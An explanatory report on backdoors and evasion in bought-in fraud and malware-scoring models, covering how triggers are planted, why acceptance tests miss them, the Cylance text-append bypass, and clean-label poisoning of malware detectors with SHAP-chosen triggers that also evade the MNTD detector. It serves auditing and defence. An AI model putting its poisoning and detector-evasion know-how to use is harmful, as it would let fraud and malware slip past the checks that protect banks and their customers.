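# Backdoors in Third-Party Fraud and Threat-Scoring Models, and How to Audit Them

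## How a bought-in scoring model works and how it can be backdoored

A scoring model is a trained classifier that gives each transaction, insurance claim, computer file or network connection a number showing how likely it is to be fraudulent or malicious. Banks, insurers and corporate security teams use these models because there are too many items for staff to review. Some institutions train their own, while others buy a finished model or a scoring service from a vendor, often without seeing the training data.

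A backdoor, also called a trojan, is behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that stays hidden until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored fraud model would give a low score to a fraudulent payment containing the trigger, so that the payment passes as safe, and would score all other payments normally. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, gives a similar example from network security. An attacker who poisons the training data of an intrusion detector could later get past it reliably by hiding the trigger in network traffic.

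### One card payment

Suppose someone uses a stolen card number to order a £640 camera at two in the morning, from a phone the bank has never seen. The payment reaches the bank as a row of fields, such as the amount, merchant, time, device and delivery address. Software first turns these fields into features, the numbers the model works on. Some features copy a field, while others combine a field with the customer's history, for example the amount as a multiple of what this customer usually spends.

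Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, a study of attacks on fraud detection, that a customer cannot edit every field. The system fills in some of them, such as the amount a loan applicant has borrowed in the past. So a usable trigger has to be in fields that the fraudster can set or at least influence.

The features then go into the model. A common type in fraud detection is gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees (XGBoost and LightGBM are two widely used software packages for building them). Each tree puts a few yes-or-no questions to the payment, such as whether the device is new or the amount is over five times the usual, and ends in a small positive or negative number. The model adds all these numbers to a starting value. The total, z, becomes a probability through the formula

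score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a natural starting value is −6.9, which by itself gives a score of 0.001. If the trees add 4.9 for the camera order, z becomes −2.0 and the score rises to 0.12.

A score of 0.12 is high for a fraud model, because frauds are so rare in the training data that the model gives low scores to almost everything. Cartella and colleagues explain that institutions therefore set the threshold far below 0.5 and tune it to their business requirements. The threshold is the score above which the bank blocks an item or sends it for review. With a threshold of 0.08, the camera order goes to an investigator, who releases or stops it. If the score had been 0.05, the bank would have approved the payment and probably nobody would have looked at it.

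European banks describe much the same arrangement. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (ECB, 2025) records meetings between European Central Bank supervisors and 13 banks, which reported using established techniques such as gradient boosting, with real-time alerts that fraud investigators follow up. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, add that some of these banks also use neural networks for fraud detection, and that none lets a model keep learning on its own after deployment. At these banks, a model therefore changes only when someone releases a new version.

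### How much institutions buy in

The best recent figures on outside suppliers come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series of surveys it runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. According to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among systems that firms rated highly material, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024.

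Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Applying their model-risk rules to vendors' models was a governance difficulty for 54% of respondents.

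The survey had 196 respondents, but most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, and Legal 500 notes that both the respondents and the scope of the questions have changed since 2024. The figures also cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show how many fraud models come from vendors. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts generative AI at 56% of reported systems.

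The ECB's workshops addressed that narrower question, and the answer was quite different. Of the ten banks that used AI for fraud detection, seven had developed it in-house, two used it through a partnership, one gave another answer and none had bought it outright. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample, but it is still a good reason not to assume that the typical large bank runs a fraud model it knows nothing about. "In-house" is a loose term, though, as the ECB also reports that banks building their own models often used risk engines, data or open-source libraries made by outsiders.

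### Backdoors, evasion and poisoning

The modern idea of a backdoored model goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper describes neural networks trained on images, some of which carried a small added mark and a false label. A network for reading handwritten digits learned to misread digits with a bright pixel in one corner, while its error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A second network, which classified US traffic signs, mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker-sized mark. It made the same mistake with a real stop sign near the researchers' office after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it.

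Their definition also applies to fraud scores. Let P(x) equal 1 if input x carries the trigger and 0 if it does not. A backdoored model matches an honestly trained one exactly or nearly wherever P(x) = 0, and gives the output the attacker chose wherever P(x) = 1. In the camera example, only payments with the trigger might reach a few of the trees' branches, which subtract 4 from the total. That would lower z from −2.0 to −6.0 and the score from 0.12 to about 0.002, well under the threshold.

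Researchers judge such an attack by two numbers, and an attacker wants both to be high. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that get the output the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate can both mislead in fraud detection. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that approves everything is 99.9% accurate, so a buyer learns little from clean accuracy. Recall, the share of frauds the model catches, is more informative, provided the buyer also checks how many honest customers the model stops. The attack success rate should be compared with the share of frauds the model misses without the trigger. A model with 80% recall already passes one fraud in five, so an attack success rate of 20% on fraudulent payments would mean that the trigger has no effect.

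A backdoor differs from evasion, in which the attacker changes an input so that an untampered model misjudges it. Cartella and colleagues tested evasion by having an algorithm alter the editable fields of frauds that a model had caught until the score fell below the threshold. They succeeded with every fraud against their own model, but the success rate was 13.6% against a deployed production system, even though they assumed that the attacker has the training data and can build a stand-in model to practise on. Evasion relies on weaknesses already in the model, and the attacker has to find a suitable change for each payment, whereas a backdoor lets the attacker choose one trigger in advance and use it for any number of frauds. Gu and colleagues also describe evasive inputs as bugs in untampered models. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if those bugs are fixed, because neural networks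 are meant to treat inputs with a certain property in a special way.

Data poisoning means planting behaviour in a model by adding or altering training examples. It is one way to make a backdoor, and people often confuse the two terms. Some poisoning does general damage without creating a backdoor. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on a jointly trained model in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a whole target class 99% of the time, which anyone testing the model would notice. Someone who can edit a finished model can also install a backdoor without touching any training data.

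### Where an attacker can get in

Many parties handle a scoring model before it scores a live payment, and what an attacker can do depends on which of those parties the attacker controls.

The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only influence the training data. They might make payments or file claims that end up in the vendor's records, or tamper with a dataset the vendor buys. They do not choose the type of model or the training settings, usually cannot control the labels, and find out whether the attack worked only by trying it. Even so, the attack can require little poisoned data. Reese and colleagues mention a successful backdoor in a recommender system built on a language model, with 1% of the training data poisoned, and rates as low as 0.005% in other settings. Those results do not come from fraud models, and rates that work on one kind of data may not work on another.

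A member of the vendor's staff can do far more. Depending on the job, an insider may be able to change the labels, the features, the training code and the test results that the buyer receives. An insider may not even need to alter the model, because a line in the software that computes the features could replace a suspicious value with a harmless one whenever the trigger appears. The payment would still get a low score, and an audit of the model file alone would miss the backdoor because the trees or weights would be sound.

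Vendors also outsource training, typically to cloud providers or contractors. In the case Gu and colleagues analyzed in detail, the customer specifies the model's structure and sends the training data, and the trainer returns the finished parameters. Before returning them, the trainer can add or relabel examples, change the learning settings or write parameters in by hand. The returned model must have the structure the customer asked for and reach the customer's target accuracy on test data the trainer has never seen. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, neither requirement made it much harder to insert a backdoor.

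A vendor may instead download a base model and train it further on its own data. The base model's publisher doesn't control that later training, so any backdoor they plant has to survive it. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining their backdoored US traffic-sign network to recognise Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The backdoor survived in a much weaker form, because the trigger lowered accuracy generally but no longer reliably made the network mistake one sign for another. In fraud scoring, this route matters mostly where the vendor uses neural networks, since developers normally train gradient-boosted trees from scratch.

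After training, the model is a file, and someone who can write to the vendor's storage or delivery channel can alter its weights or trees directly. Reese and colleagues list this as a separate method because the attacker doesn't need to touch the training data. They also describe architectural backdoors, in which the attacker changes the model's structure but not the training data or weights. An attacker at this stage has precise control over the model but may know little about the bank's payments, and would then have to guess which triggers are rare and which changes will leave ordinary scores unaffected.

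Updates reopen all these routes after the buyer has finished checking. *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a forum chaired by Bank of England and FCA officials, note that firms may have limited control over vendors' changes, which often come at short notice. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the buyer receives no file and may not know that anything has changed. According to Lewis Silkin's account of the UK survey, respondents widely reported reviews and vendor checks before deployment, but much less often reported monitoring and periodic review afterwards. An attacker who could choose when to insert a backdoor would therefore wait for the second or third release.

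### What the losses look like to the bank

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 800 of the frauds, so recall is 80%. Now suppose that 50 of the day's frauds carry a trigger that always works, and that without it these 50 would have been as likely to be caught as the rest.

| Frauds in a day | Number | Caught by an honest model | Caught by the backdoored model |
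|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 950 | 760 | 760 |
| With the trigger | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 760 (76%) |

The bank loses 40 catches, because the honest model would have missed ten of the 50 anyway. More generally, if r is the model's ordinary recall, f the share of frauds that carry the trigger and a the attack success rate, then

recall = (1 − f) × r + f × (1 − a).

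With r = 0.8, f = 0.05 and a = 1, this gives 0.76. Forty more mistakes in a million payments lower overall accuracy by only 0.004 percentage points.

The bank would probably notice if recall fell from 80% to 76% and stayed there. Chance alone moves the daily number of catches by about 13 either way (the square root of 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), so a steady loss of 40 would show up on a chart. But the bank could easily attribute the loss to concept drift, in which models become less accurate as fraudsters change their methods. Cartella and colleagues give concept drift as the reason fraud systems need so much maintenance. The fraud team would then most likely ask the vendor to retrain the model, and if the backdoor came from the vendor's data or staff, the retrained model may well contain it again.

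A more patient thief would be even harder to detect. With ten triggered frauds a day, the bank would miss eight that it would otherwise have caught, which is less than the normal daily variation. The bank's figures are also late and incomplete, because it learns of a missed fraud only when a customer or merchant complains.

### Why acceptance tests miss the trigger

Before a new model goes live, a careful buyer tests it on past payments whose outcomes are known. Gu and colleagues include this check in their description of the attack, in which the customer accepts the model only if its accuracy on held-out data reaches a set target. Their backdoored networks passed because the held-out data contained no triggers.

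The arithmetic for payments is just as discouraging. Suppose the trigger is a combination of field values that turns up by chance once in 10 million payments, and the buyer tests on 100,000. The expected number of triggered payments in the test set is 0.01, and the chance that there is at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%.

The buyer's chance of detecting the backdoor is even lower than that. A payment that carries the trigger by accident is almost certainly genuine, because 999 payments in 1,000 are, so the backdoored model passes the test by correctly scoring it as safe. To see the model make a mistake, the buyer needs a fraud that carries the trigger by accident, and a sample of 100,000 ordinary payments has about one chance in 100,000 of including one.

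Buyers can improve the odds by filling the test set with known frauds. If half of the 100,000 payments are fraudulent, the chance of including at least one triggered fraud rises to roughly 0.5%. Even then, a model with 80% recall misses about 10,000 of the 50,000 frauds, so one more miss would not attract attention. For a 95% chance of including a triggered fraud, the test would need about 30 million frauds, which would take the bank 82 years to collect at 1,000 a day.

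These figures assume that the attacker has not yet used the trigger. If the test data were collected after the fraud began, they will include triggered payments, labelled as fraud wherever someone reported them, and the buyer has a much better chance of detecting the backdoor. The figures also assume that the trigger is rare. A trigger that occurred by accident once in 100,000 payments would have a 63% chance of appearing in the ordinary test set, but again almost always on a genuine payment, where the low score looks correct. An attacker has good reason to pick a rarer trigger, and a buyer who wants to find it has to search for it deliberately.

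## Two failures in security products: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cylance in 2019

Tests can also miss faults that nobody planted, as happened with two well-known security products. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. The cause was an ordinary software bug, which engineers found and removed within days. In July 2019 researchers showed that adding text copied from a video game to malicious files made Cylance's antivirus software pass most of them as safe. This fault was in a trained model, and outside experts doubted that the vendor had fixed it.

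### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that companies and public bodies install on their computers. Its sensor, the software on each machine, watches for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike delivers program code and machine-learning models in new versions of its sensor. Between versions, it sends small files of detection rules to respond quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes these rules as configuration data, not code, and as separate from the machine-learning models. The outage began with a rule file, so it was not a failure of AI.

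Before the outage, CrowdStrike checked rule files much less thoroughly than code. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company tried each sensor version on its own machines, then released it to early adopters, then to everybody else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike stress-tested each new type of rule once, but after that, new files of such rules only had to pass an automatic check by a program called the Content Validator. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee in September 2024 that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each one to all customers at the same time.

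The fault dated from February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor added a type of rule for attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism through which programs exchange data. The definition of this rule type listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. For each field, a rule could contain either a pattern to match or a wildcard, which accepts anything. The sensor did not read the missing value as long as the 21st field held a wildcard. CrowdStrike's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in that field. The first four rules of this type, released in March and April, also worked normally.

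On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more, and one of them had a real pattern in the 21st field. The Content Validator passed it because CrowdStrike had written the check assuming that the sensor would supply 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor looked for the 21st entry in a list of only 20. It treated whatever came next in memory as an address and tried to read from that address, which crashed Windows.

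CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the world's total. Many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) cites an estimated cost of more than $5.4 billion to the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. At first, staff had to restart each one by hand and delete the file. Automated methods followed, and about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July.

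### Why the CrowdStrike fault was easy to trace and fix

Engineers had little trouble finding the cause of the crashes. The affected computers failed in the same way, and the memory record that Windows saves during a crash identified CrowdStrike's driver and the instruction that had attempted the read. The company published an example showing 20 valid entries followed by an invalid 21st. Anyone with the same sensor version and rule file could reproduce the crash. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) adds that the company's own analysis and a third-party review found that attackers could not exploit the bug.

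Most of the repairs were equally specific. By 25 July, engineers had added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. Two days later, the software that builds the sensor began checking that the number of inputs matched the definition. CrowdStrike also corrected the sensor to supply 21 values, changed the Content Validator, and wrote tests that put a real pattern in each field in turn. Each change removed a known error, and a simple test could show whether it had worked.

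The company also changed how it releases rule files. They now go first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to customers who volunteered as early adopters, and then to the rest. Customers can postpone them, and CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes an option to lock a computer to a particular version of the rules. Meyers told the subcommittee that the company was now treating these updates as code, which he did not believe was standard practice in the industry.

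That change matters to anyone who buys a scoring model. A trained model is also a file of numbers that other software reads, and a vendor may well handle it as data. But a new set of trees, a different threshold or a new entry in a list of exceptions can alter a bank's decisions as much as new code can. CrowdStrike already shipped its machine-learning models with the sensor, so they went through the stricter process. Another vendor may not do the same, so a buyer has to ask how it releases model updates.

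Staged release is less useful against a backdoor than against a bug, however. It catches bugs because the first few machines crash or raise many false alarms, and the vendor stops the update before it reaches the rest. A backdoored fraud model would show no problems at any stage unless somebody happened to use the trigger. Locking the version helps more, because the model stays the same while an auditor examines it. But as Meyers pointed out to the subcommittee, customers who wait to update go without the latest information about threats.

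### How Cylance's antivirus scored a file

Cylance, a subsidiary of BlackBerry, sold an antivirus product called CylancePROTECT, which used a neural network to decide whether a program file was malicious. *Cylance, I Kill You!*, published by the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber on 18 July 2019, explains how the product scored files and how the firm's researchers defeated it.

The score ran from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless, so a high score meant safe, the opposite of a fraud score. The software began by measuring the file. It recorded such things as the file's creation date, the number of sections it had, the system functions it used and the pieces of text in it. From these measurements it computed 7,000 features. Three tables of weights then reduced the 7,000 features to 256 numbers, those to another 256, and those to a single score:

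score = f(C · f(B · f(A · x))).

Here x is the list of features, A, B and C are the tables of weights, and f is a simple curve that keeps results within a fixed range. Skylight Cyber found that the result ranged from −1 to +1, and the product's logs showed it multiplied by 1,000. Tables of this size hold about 1.86 million weights (7,000 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256), and no single weight has a meaning that a reviewer could look up.

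After the model scored a file, the product compared the file with a list of exceptions. The list contained a few dozen families of programs that the developers had marked as safe or malicious. If the file was similar enough to one of these families, the product overrode the model's score. Skylight Cyber guessed that the developers had needed a quick way to correct the model's mistakes. One entry was named after an online game, which the firm later revealed to be *Rocket League*.

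### Why text from a game made malware look safe

The researchers first considered disguising a malicious file as one of the programs on the list. They gave this up because the comparison used thousands of features, some very hard to change. But they suspected that the developers had also retrained the main model to accept the game, and that the retrained model might give too much weight to features typical of the game. Many of the 7,000 features depended on whether the file contained particular pieces of text, which are easy to add.

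They tried this on Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords. An altered copy's score rose from −852 to +999 when they added text from the game's program file to the end.

The added text did not stop the malicious program from running, but the antivirus software still counted it when assessing the file. The signs that the file was harmless now outweighed the signs that it was malicious, all of which were still present. Any model that adds up evidence is vulnerable to this if an attacker can add favourable evidence without removing the unfavourable evidence. A thief might do the same to a fraud model by adding a cheap item to a stolen-card order, if the model had learned that only honest customers buy that item.

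Skylight Cyber then tested the method on more files. The ten most common malicious programs of May 2019, according to a list from the Center for Internet Security, all passed as safe. The researchers also collected 384 malicious files from online repositories. When they added the text several times, 340 of the files (88.54%) passed, with an average score of 750. CPO Magazine reported 83%, which is probably the result of adding the text only once.

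These researchers had close to white-box access, although they said they were not AI experts. The model was on every customer's computer in encrypted form, and they worked out how to decrypt it. They could also call the scoring function directly on as many files as they liked. Most importantly, they could read the list of exceptions, which suggested where to look. A bank that sends payments to a vendor's server and gets back scores has none of this access, and would have had to find the right game by luck.

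### What Cylance disputed and what it changed

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the flaw but rejected the word "universal". The company said that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances, and that the product had other defences, such as memory protection and script control. Skylight Cyber had run several of its modified files on machines with Cylance installed, and nothing stopped them, which counts against the company's reply, at least for those files.

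The two sides also disagreed about how often the method worked. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that coordinates responses to security flaws, gave the reported success rate as about 85% and Cylance's figure as 50% in its notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). It concluded that an attacker would need little effort in either case. At 50%, an attacker with three different malicious programs would have an 87.5% chance of getting at least one past the model, if the results were independent.

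BlackBerry Cylance said it had added controls to detect manipulated features before they reached the model, strengthened the model against cases where a few features dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The update reached connected computers automatically from 21 July, three days after Skylight Cyber published its findings. Cylance told the center that it had fully fixed the flaw.

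The center accepted that the update should block the particular text that Skylight Cyber had used and make similar tricks harder to find. But it expected no easy solution, because machine-learning models often rely too heavily on a few details, and it thought attackers could almost certainly still fool the model by manipulating the remaining features. It based this judgment on successful attacks against similar neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, but conceded that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. It advised keeping other kinds of detection running alongside the model.

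Skylight Cyber gave similar advice. Its researcher Adi Ashkenazy said in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the danger depends on how much a product relies on its AI model. He thought that Symantec and Trend Micro relied on theirs too little to be at risk. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that its method still worked on the home edition of Cylance's product. Cylance had said that the business edition was safe, but Skylight Cyber could not check this.

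### A backdoor without an intruder

Nobody is known to have tampered with Cylance's model, so the bypass counts as evasion under the definitions used for fraud models. In practice it worked much like a backdoor, since adding one piece of text got most malicious files past the model, while files without it got their usual scores. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of models that analyse program code, uses "natural backdoor" for this kind of weakness, in which a model trained without interference learns a misleading association from its data. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies intent.

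Intent would have been very hard to judge from the model alone. If a Cylance developer had put the game on the list and retrained the model to help a criminal group, the same text could have raised the same files to the same scores, and Skylight Cyber's experiments would have had identical results. An investigator could not tell the two cases apart, and a vendor could not clear its own staff, without records of the model's provenance, including who added the entry, what complaint or test result prompted it, and which files went into the retraining.

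### Bugs and backdoors compared

Attackers can plant backdoors in ordinary software too. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network-management product, and customers installed it because they trusted the vendor. The table compares that kind of attack with the CrowdStrike and Cylance failures and with a backdoor planted in a model. The example of a model backdoor comes from an experiment.

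| | Software bug | Software backdoor | Unplanned model flaw | Planted model backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | CrowdStrike, 2024 | SolarWinds, 2020 | Cylance, 2019 | Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network |
| Where the fault sits | In code, or in a mismatch between code and data | In code that an attacker added | In weights or trees learned from data | In weights or trees, or in the model's structure |
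| Does reading the code reveal it? | Often | Often, if the reviewer has the version that customers run | Rarely, though features and exception lists may give hints | Rarely, unless the attacker changed the structure |
| Do normal tests set it off? | Often, but not if every test avoids the faulty case | Rarely, because the attacker hides it | Rarely, because few test items contain the pattern | Almost never, if the trigger is rare |
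| How could someone show intent? | Change records, which usually point to a mistake | Code with no honest purpose, and records of who inserted it | Training records, which may show an innocent cause | Poisoned examples or altered files, and records of who made them |
| What does a fix require? | A patch, and a test that confirms it | Removing the code and shutting the attacker out | New training, different features or extra defences | A replacement model from data and code that the vendor has checked |

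The first two columns simplify the comparison. Anyone who compared the definition with the code could have seen the CrowdStrike bug, yet it went unnoticed for nearly five months because every test and every early rule avoided the faulty case. In that respect it resembled a backdoor. But the fault became obvious when it crashed millions of computers, whereas a scoring model gives no such sign when it passes a fraudulent payment.

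*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) argues that reports of model flaws are hard to confirm because a model has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. It is clear whether a computer has crashed, but a malicious file that gets past an antivirus model may be one the model would have missed without any exploit.

People disagree about whether all the changes in the last row of the table count as fixes. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) reserves the word "fixed" for a patch that removes the vulnerable code or for taking the system out of use. A measure that only makes a flaw harder to exploit, such as filtering inputs, is a mitigation. By this standard, CrowdStrike's changes to the sensor were fixes. Cylance's were a mixture, since removing a feature ends attacks through that feature, while a control that detects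 manipulation leaves the model's underlying behavior unchanged. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), which draws on a workshop of specialists, warns that machine-learning engineers do not usually make these distinctions and that some flaws in AI may have no patch. When a vendor says it has fixed a model, the buyer should therefore ask what changed and how the vendor tested it.

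The usual warning system for software flaws is of limited help here. It relies on CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for known flaws, usually in particular versions of a product. Spring and colleagues counted about 140,000 of them in August 2020. Companies' scanning tools look for these numbers, and US federal agencies in effect have to patch only the flaws that have one. The system works well for bugs in machine-learning libraries, but according to Spring and colleagues it was not designed for flaws in learning methods or trained models. Two of these researchers had also written the CERT Coordination Center's notice on Cylance, which lists no CVE number. A bank that relied on CVE numbers for warnings would have heard about a flaw like Cylance's only from the press or the vendor.

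### The public record of planted backdoors

Cylance's flaw was unintentional, as far as anyone knows. *Outsourced Intelligence*, a February 2026 commentary on the risks of bought-in decision systems, looked for deliberate flaws and found no publicly confirmed case. For example, nobody had shown that a vendor's credit-scoring model secretly approved fraudulent loans, or that a planted trigger made a working claims model misjudge claims. The commentary is one writer's assessment, not a systematic survey, and its examples come more from lending and insurance than from antivirus or network security.

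It also gives reasons not to be very reassured by the lack of cases. Outsiders see little of how these models work, few organisations have the skills to look for a backdoor, and intent is hard to prove. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* reports that several workshop participants thought flaws in AI attract so much attention that organisations may prefer not to learn of their own. The Cylance flaw became public because the people who found it chose to publish it, whereas a criminal who found it first would have had good reason to keep it secret.

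But there may be few reported backdoors simply because criminals have easier ways in. To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access to a vendor's data, staff or files, and must then wait for the model to go live. Evasion needs no such access, and stolen passwords and fake job offers still work well. The Block (2026) reported that attackers who stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used an infected work computer and an internal AI tool to reach its wallet systems. That was a different failure, because they misused a tool's access and did not plant behaviour in a model. We cannot tell from the public record how much of the lack of reports is due to attackers' lack of interest in backdoors and how much to defenders' inability to detect them.

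## Malware detectors poisoned through the samples their vendors collect

An attacker can reach training data most easily in the antivirus industry, because vendors train their models partly on files that strangers send in. Since 2020, researchers have shown on public datasets that adding a fairly small number of altered harmless files to the training data can make a malware detector pass malicious files that carry a trigger. It is less clear how well this would work against a vendor's own collection.

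### Where the training files come from

Malware detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files for training, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes companies' in-house programs and many versions of popular ones. Malware also keeps changing, so vendors have to retrain their detectors regularly.

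Many of the files come from sharing platforms. A conference talk, *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2019), describes VirusTotal and ReversingLabs as feeds made up largely of user-submitted files. VirusTotal runs each file through dozens of antivirus engines, and vendors can use the verdicts as labels. According to *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), antivirus companies also collect files from their software on millions of customers' computers and from honeypots, decoy machines that attract attacks.

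An outsider can therefore get a file to a vendor by uploading it, but cannot choose its label, because the engines assign it. For this reason, the attacks use clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned example keeps its correct label. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and uploads them, and the vendor correctly labels them harmless. If enough of these programs reach the training set, the model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. The attacker then adds the same trigger to malware so that the model will classify it as harmless.

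### Choosing a trigger with attribution scores

The detectors in this experiment work on a list of measurements, such as a file's size and the version numbers in its header. An attacker has to decide which of these to change and what values to give them. Severi and colleagues made both choices with SHAP, a method that developers normally use to explain a model's decisions. For any one file, SHAP divides the model's total, z, into a starting value and a contribution from each feature:

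z = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ.

Here a positive contribution from a feature pushes the file towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "harmless". Summing the absolute values of a feature's contributions over all files shows how much the model relies on that feature. The attacker picks influential features, because changing ones that the model hardly uses would have little effect.

The researchers chose the values in two ways. In separate selection, they set each feature independently to a value that was rare or gave the model only weak evidence either way. Almost no ordinary file has the resulting combination, so the model learns it easily, but the poisoned files look unusual. In combined selection, they built the trigger from values that occur together in real harmless files. Hundreds or thousands of ordinary files may share such a combination, so the poisoned ones blend in.

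### How far detection fell

The main tests used EMBER, a public dataset of measurements from 1.1 million Windows programs. Its training set has 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious. Severi and colleagues trained a neural network and a LightGBM model with 100 trees. Before any tampering, the neural network missed 1.1% of malware and the LightGBM model missed 1.7%.

They then poisoned 6,000 harmless files, or 1% of the training set, with a trigger that used eight of the 2,351 features. Before the attack, the LightGBM model caught all the malware in the comparison. Afterwards, it caught less than 3% of the same files when they carried the trigger. With a 16-feature trigger, 1,500 poisoned files were enough to produce the same effect. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and false alarms hardly rose.

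The neural network was harder to fool. At the same 1% poisoning rate, it took a 32-feature trigger to cut detection to 5% and a 128-feature trigger to cut it below 1%.

The attack worked without access to the vendor's model. A trigger designed on the neural network lowered the LightGBM model's detection rate by about 82 percentage points. A trigger designed with a fifth of the training data worked almost as well as one designed with all of it. However, the attacker always knew which features the model used, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

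### Keeping the altered files working

In those tests the researchers changed numbers in a dataset. A real attacker has to change the program itself, so that it produces the right measurements and still runs. This requirement ruled out most of the features, because EMBER scrambles them, which makes it extremely difficult to set a chosen value. Of the 35 that remained, the researchers could use only 17, because some depended on each other.

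Severi and colleagues wrote a tool to set these 17 features in real files and tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs. With the trigger for the LightGBM model, the tool altered 75 of the harmless programs, all of which still behaved harmlessly on an isolated test system. Of the malicious programs, 93 behaved maliciously before the changes, but only 47 could be given the trigger and still did so afterward. That may be enough for a criminal, who can also write new malware to suit the trigger.

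The restriction made the attack much weaker. With 1% of the data poisoned, the LightGBM model detected 56% of triggered malware under separate selection and 83% under combined selection. In another experiment, where the attacker could only submit files and see the model's output, the model detected 45%. Raising the poisoned share to 2% restored most of the attack's lost effectiveness.

The method also worked on other file types. Poisoning 1.5% of the data cut detection of triggered PDFs to 21%, and poisoning 2% cut detection of triggered Android apps to 43%. Severi and colleagues expected the method to extend to feature-based models outside security, and other researchers have since poisoned tables of transactions and claims. The US programme TrojAI used the same approach to build test rounds for backdoor detectors.

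### Backdoors that protect one malware family

This kind of trigger works for anyone's malware. Yang and colleagues argue that malware authors have little reason to protect their rivals, and that a backdoor with such a broad effect is easier to find.

They checked the second point with MNTD, a tool that examines finished models. It trains thousands of practice models, half of them with random backdoors, and learns to tell the two groups apart from their responses to selected inputs. MNTD scored 0.919 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) at recognising models they had backdoored with combined selection. But they had poisoned 4% of the data, which probably made the backdoor easier to find than at 1%.

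Yang and colleagues then designed a trigger that works only in combination with traits that the attacker's own malware family already has. They tested it on a neural network and about 150,000 Android apps, with malware from 400 families. They poisoned only 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps. They tried ten families, and between 74% and 98% of each family's triggered files passed as harmless. The trigger also let through between 9% and 66% of other malware, so it was not always very selective. Even so, MNTD scored no higher than 0.557 on the families they tested it against, which is barely better than guessing.

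The attack still worked when the researchers built the triggers from working code taken from harmless apps. For three families, 79% to 93% of files passed. Even when they trained the model on two-thirds of a family's existing files with the correct labels, at least 88% of the triggered files still passed. But the apps all dated from 2015 and 2016, and the researchers mixed old and new ones at random, so the results don't show how long such a backdoor would last as malware changes.

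### Relabelling and removing duplicates

Vendors curate the samples they train on. They can update labels, drop duplicates and filter out odd files, and these steps might defeat an attack that works on a fixed public dataset.

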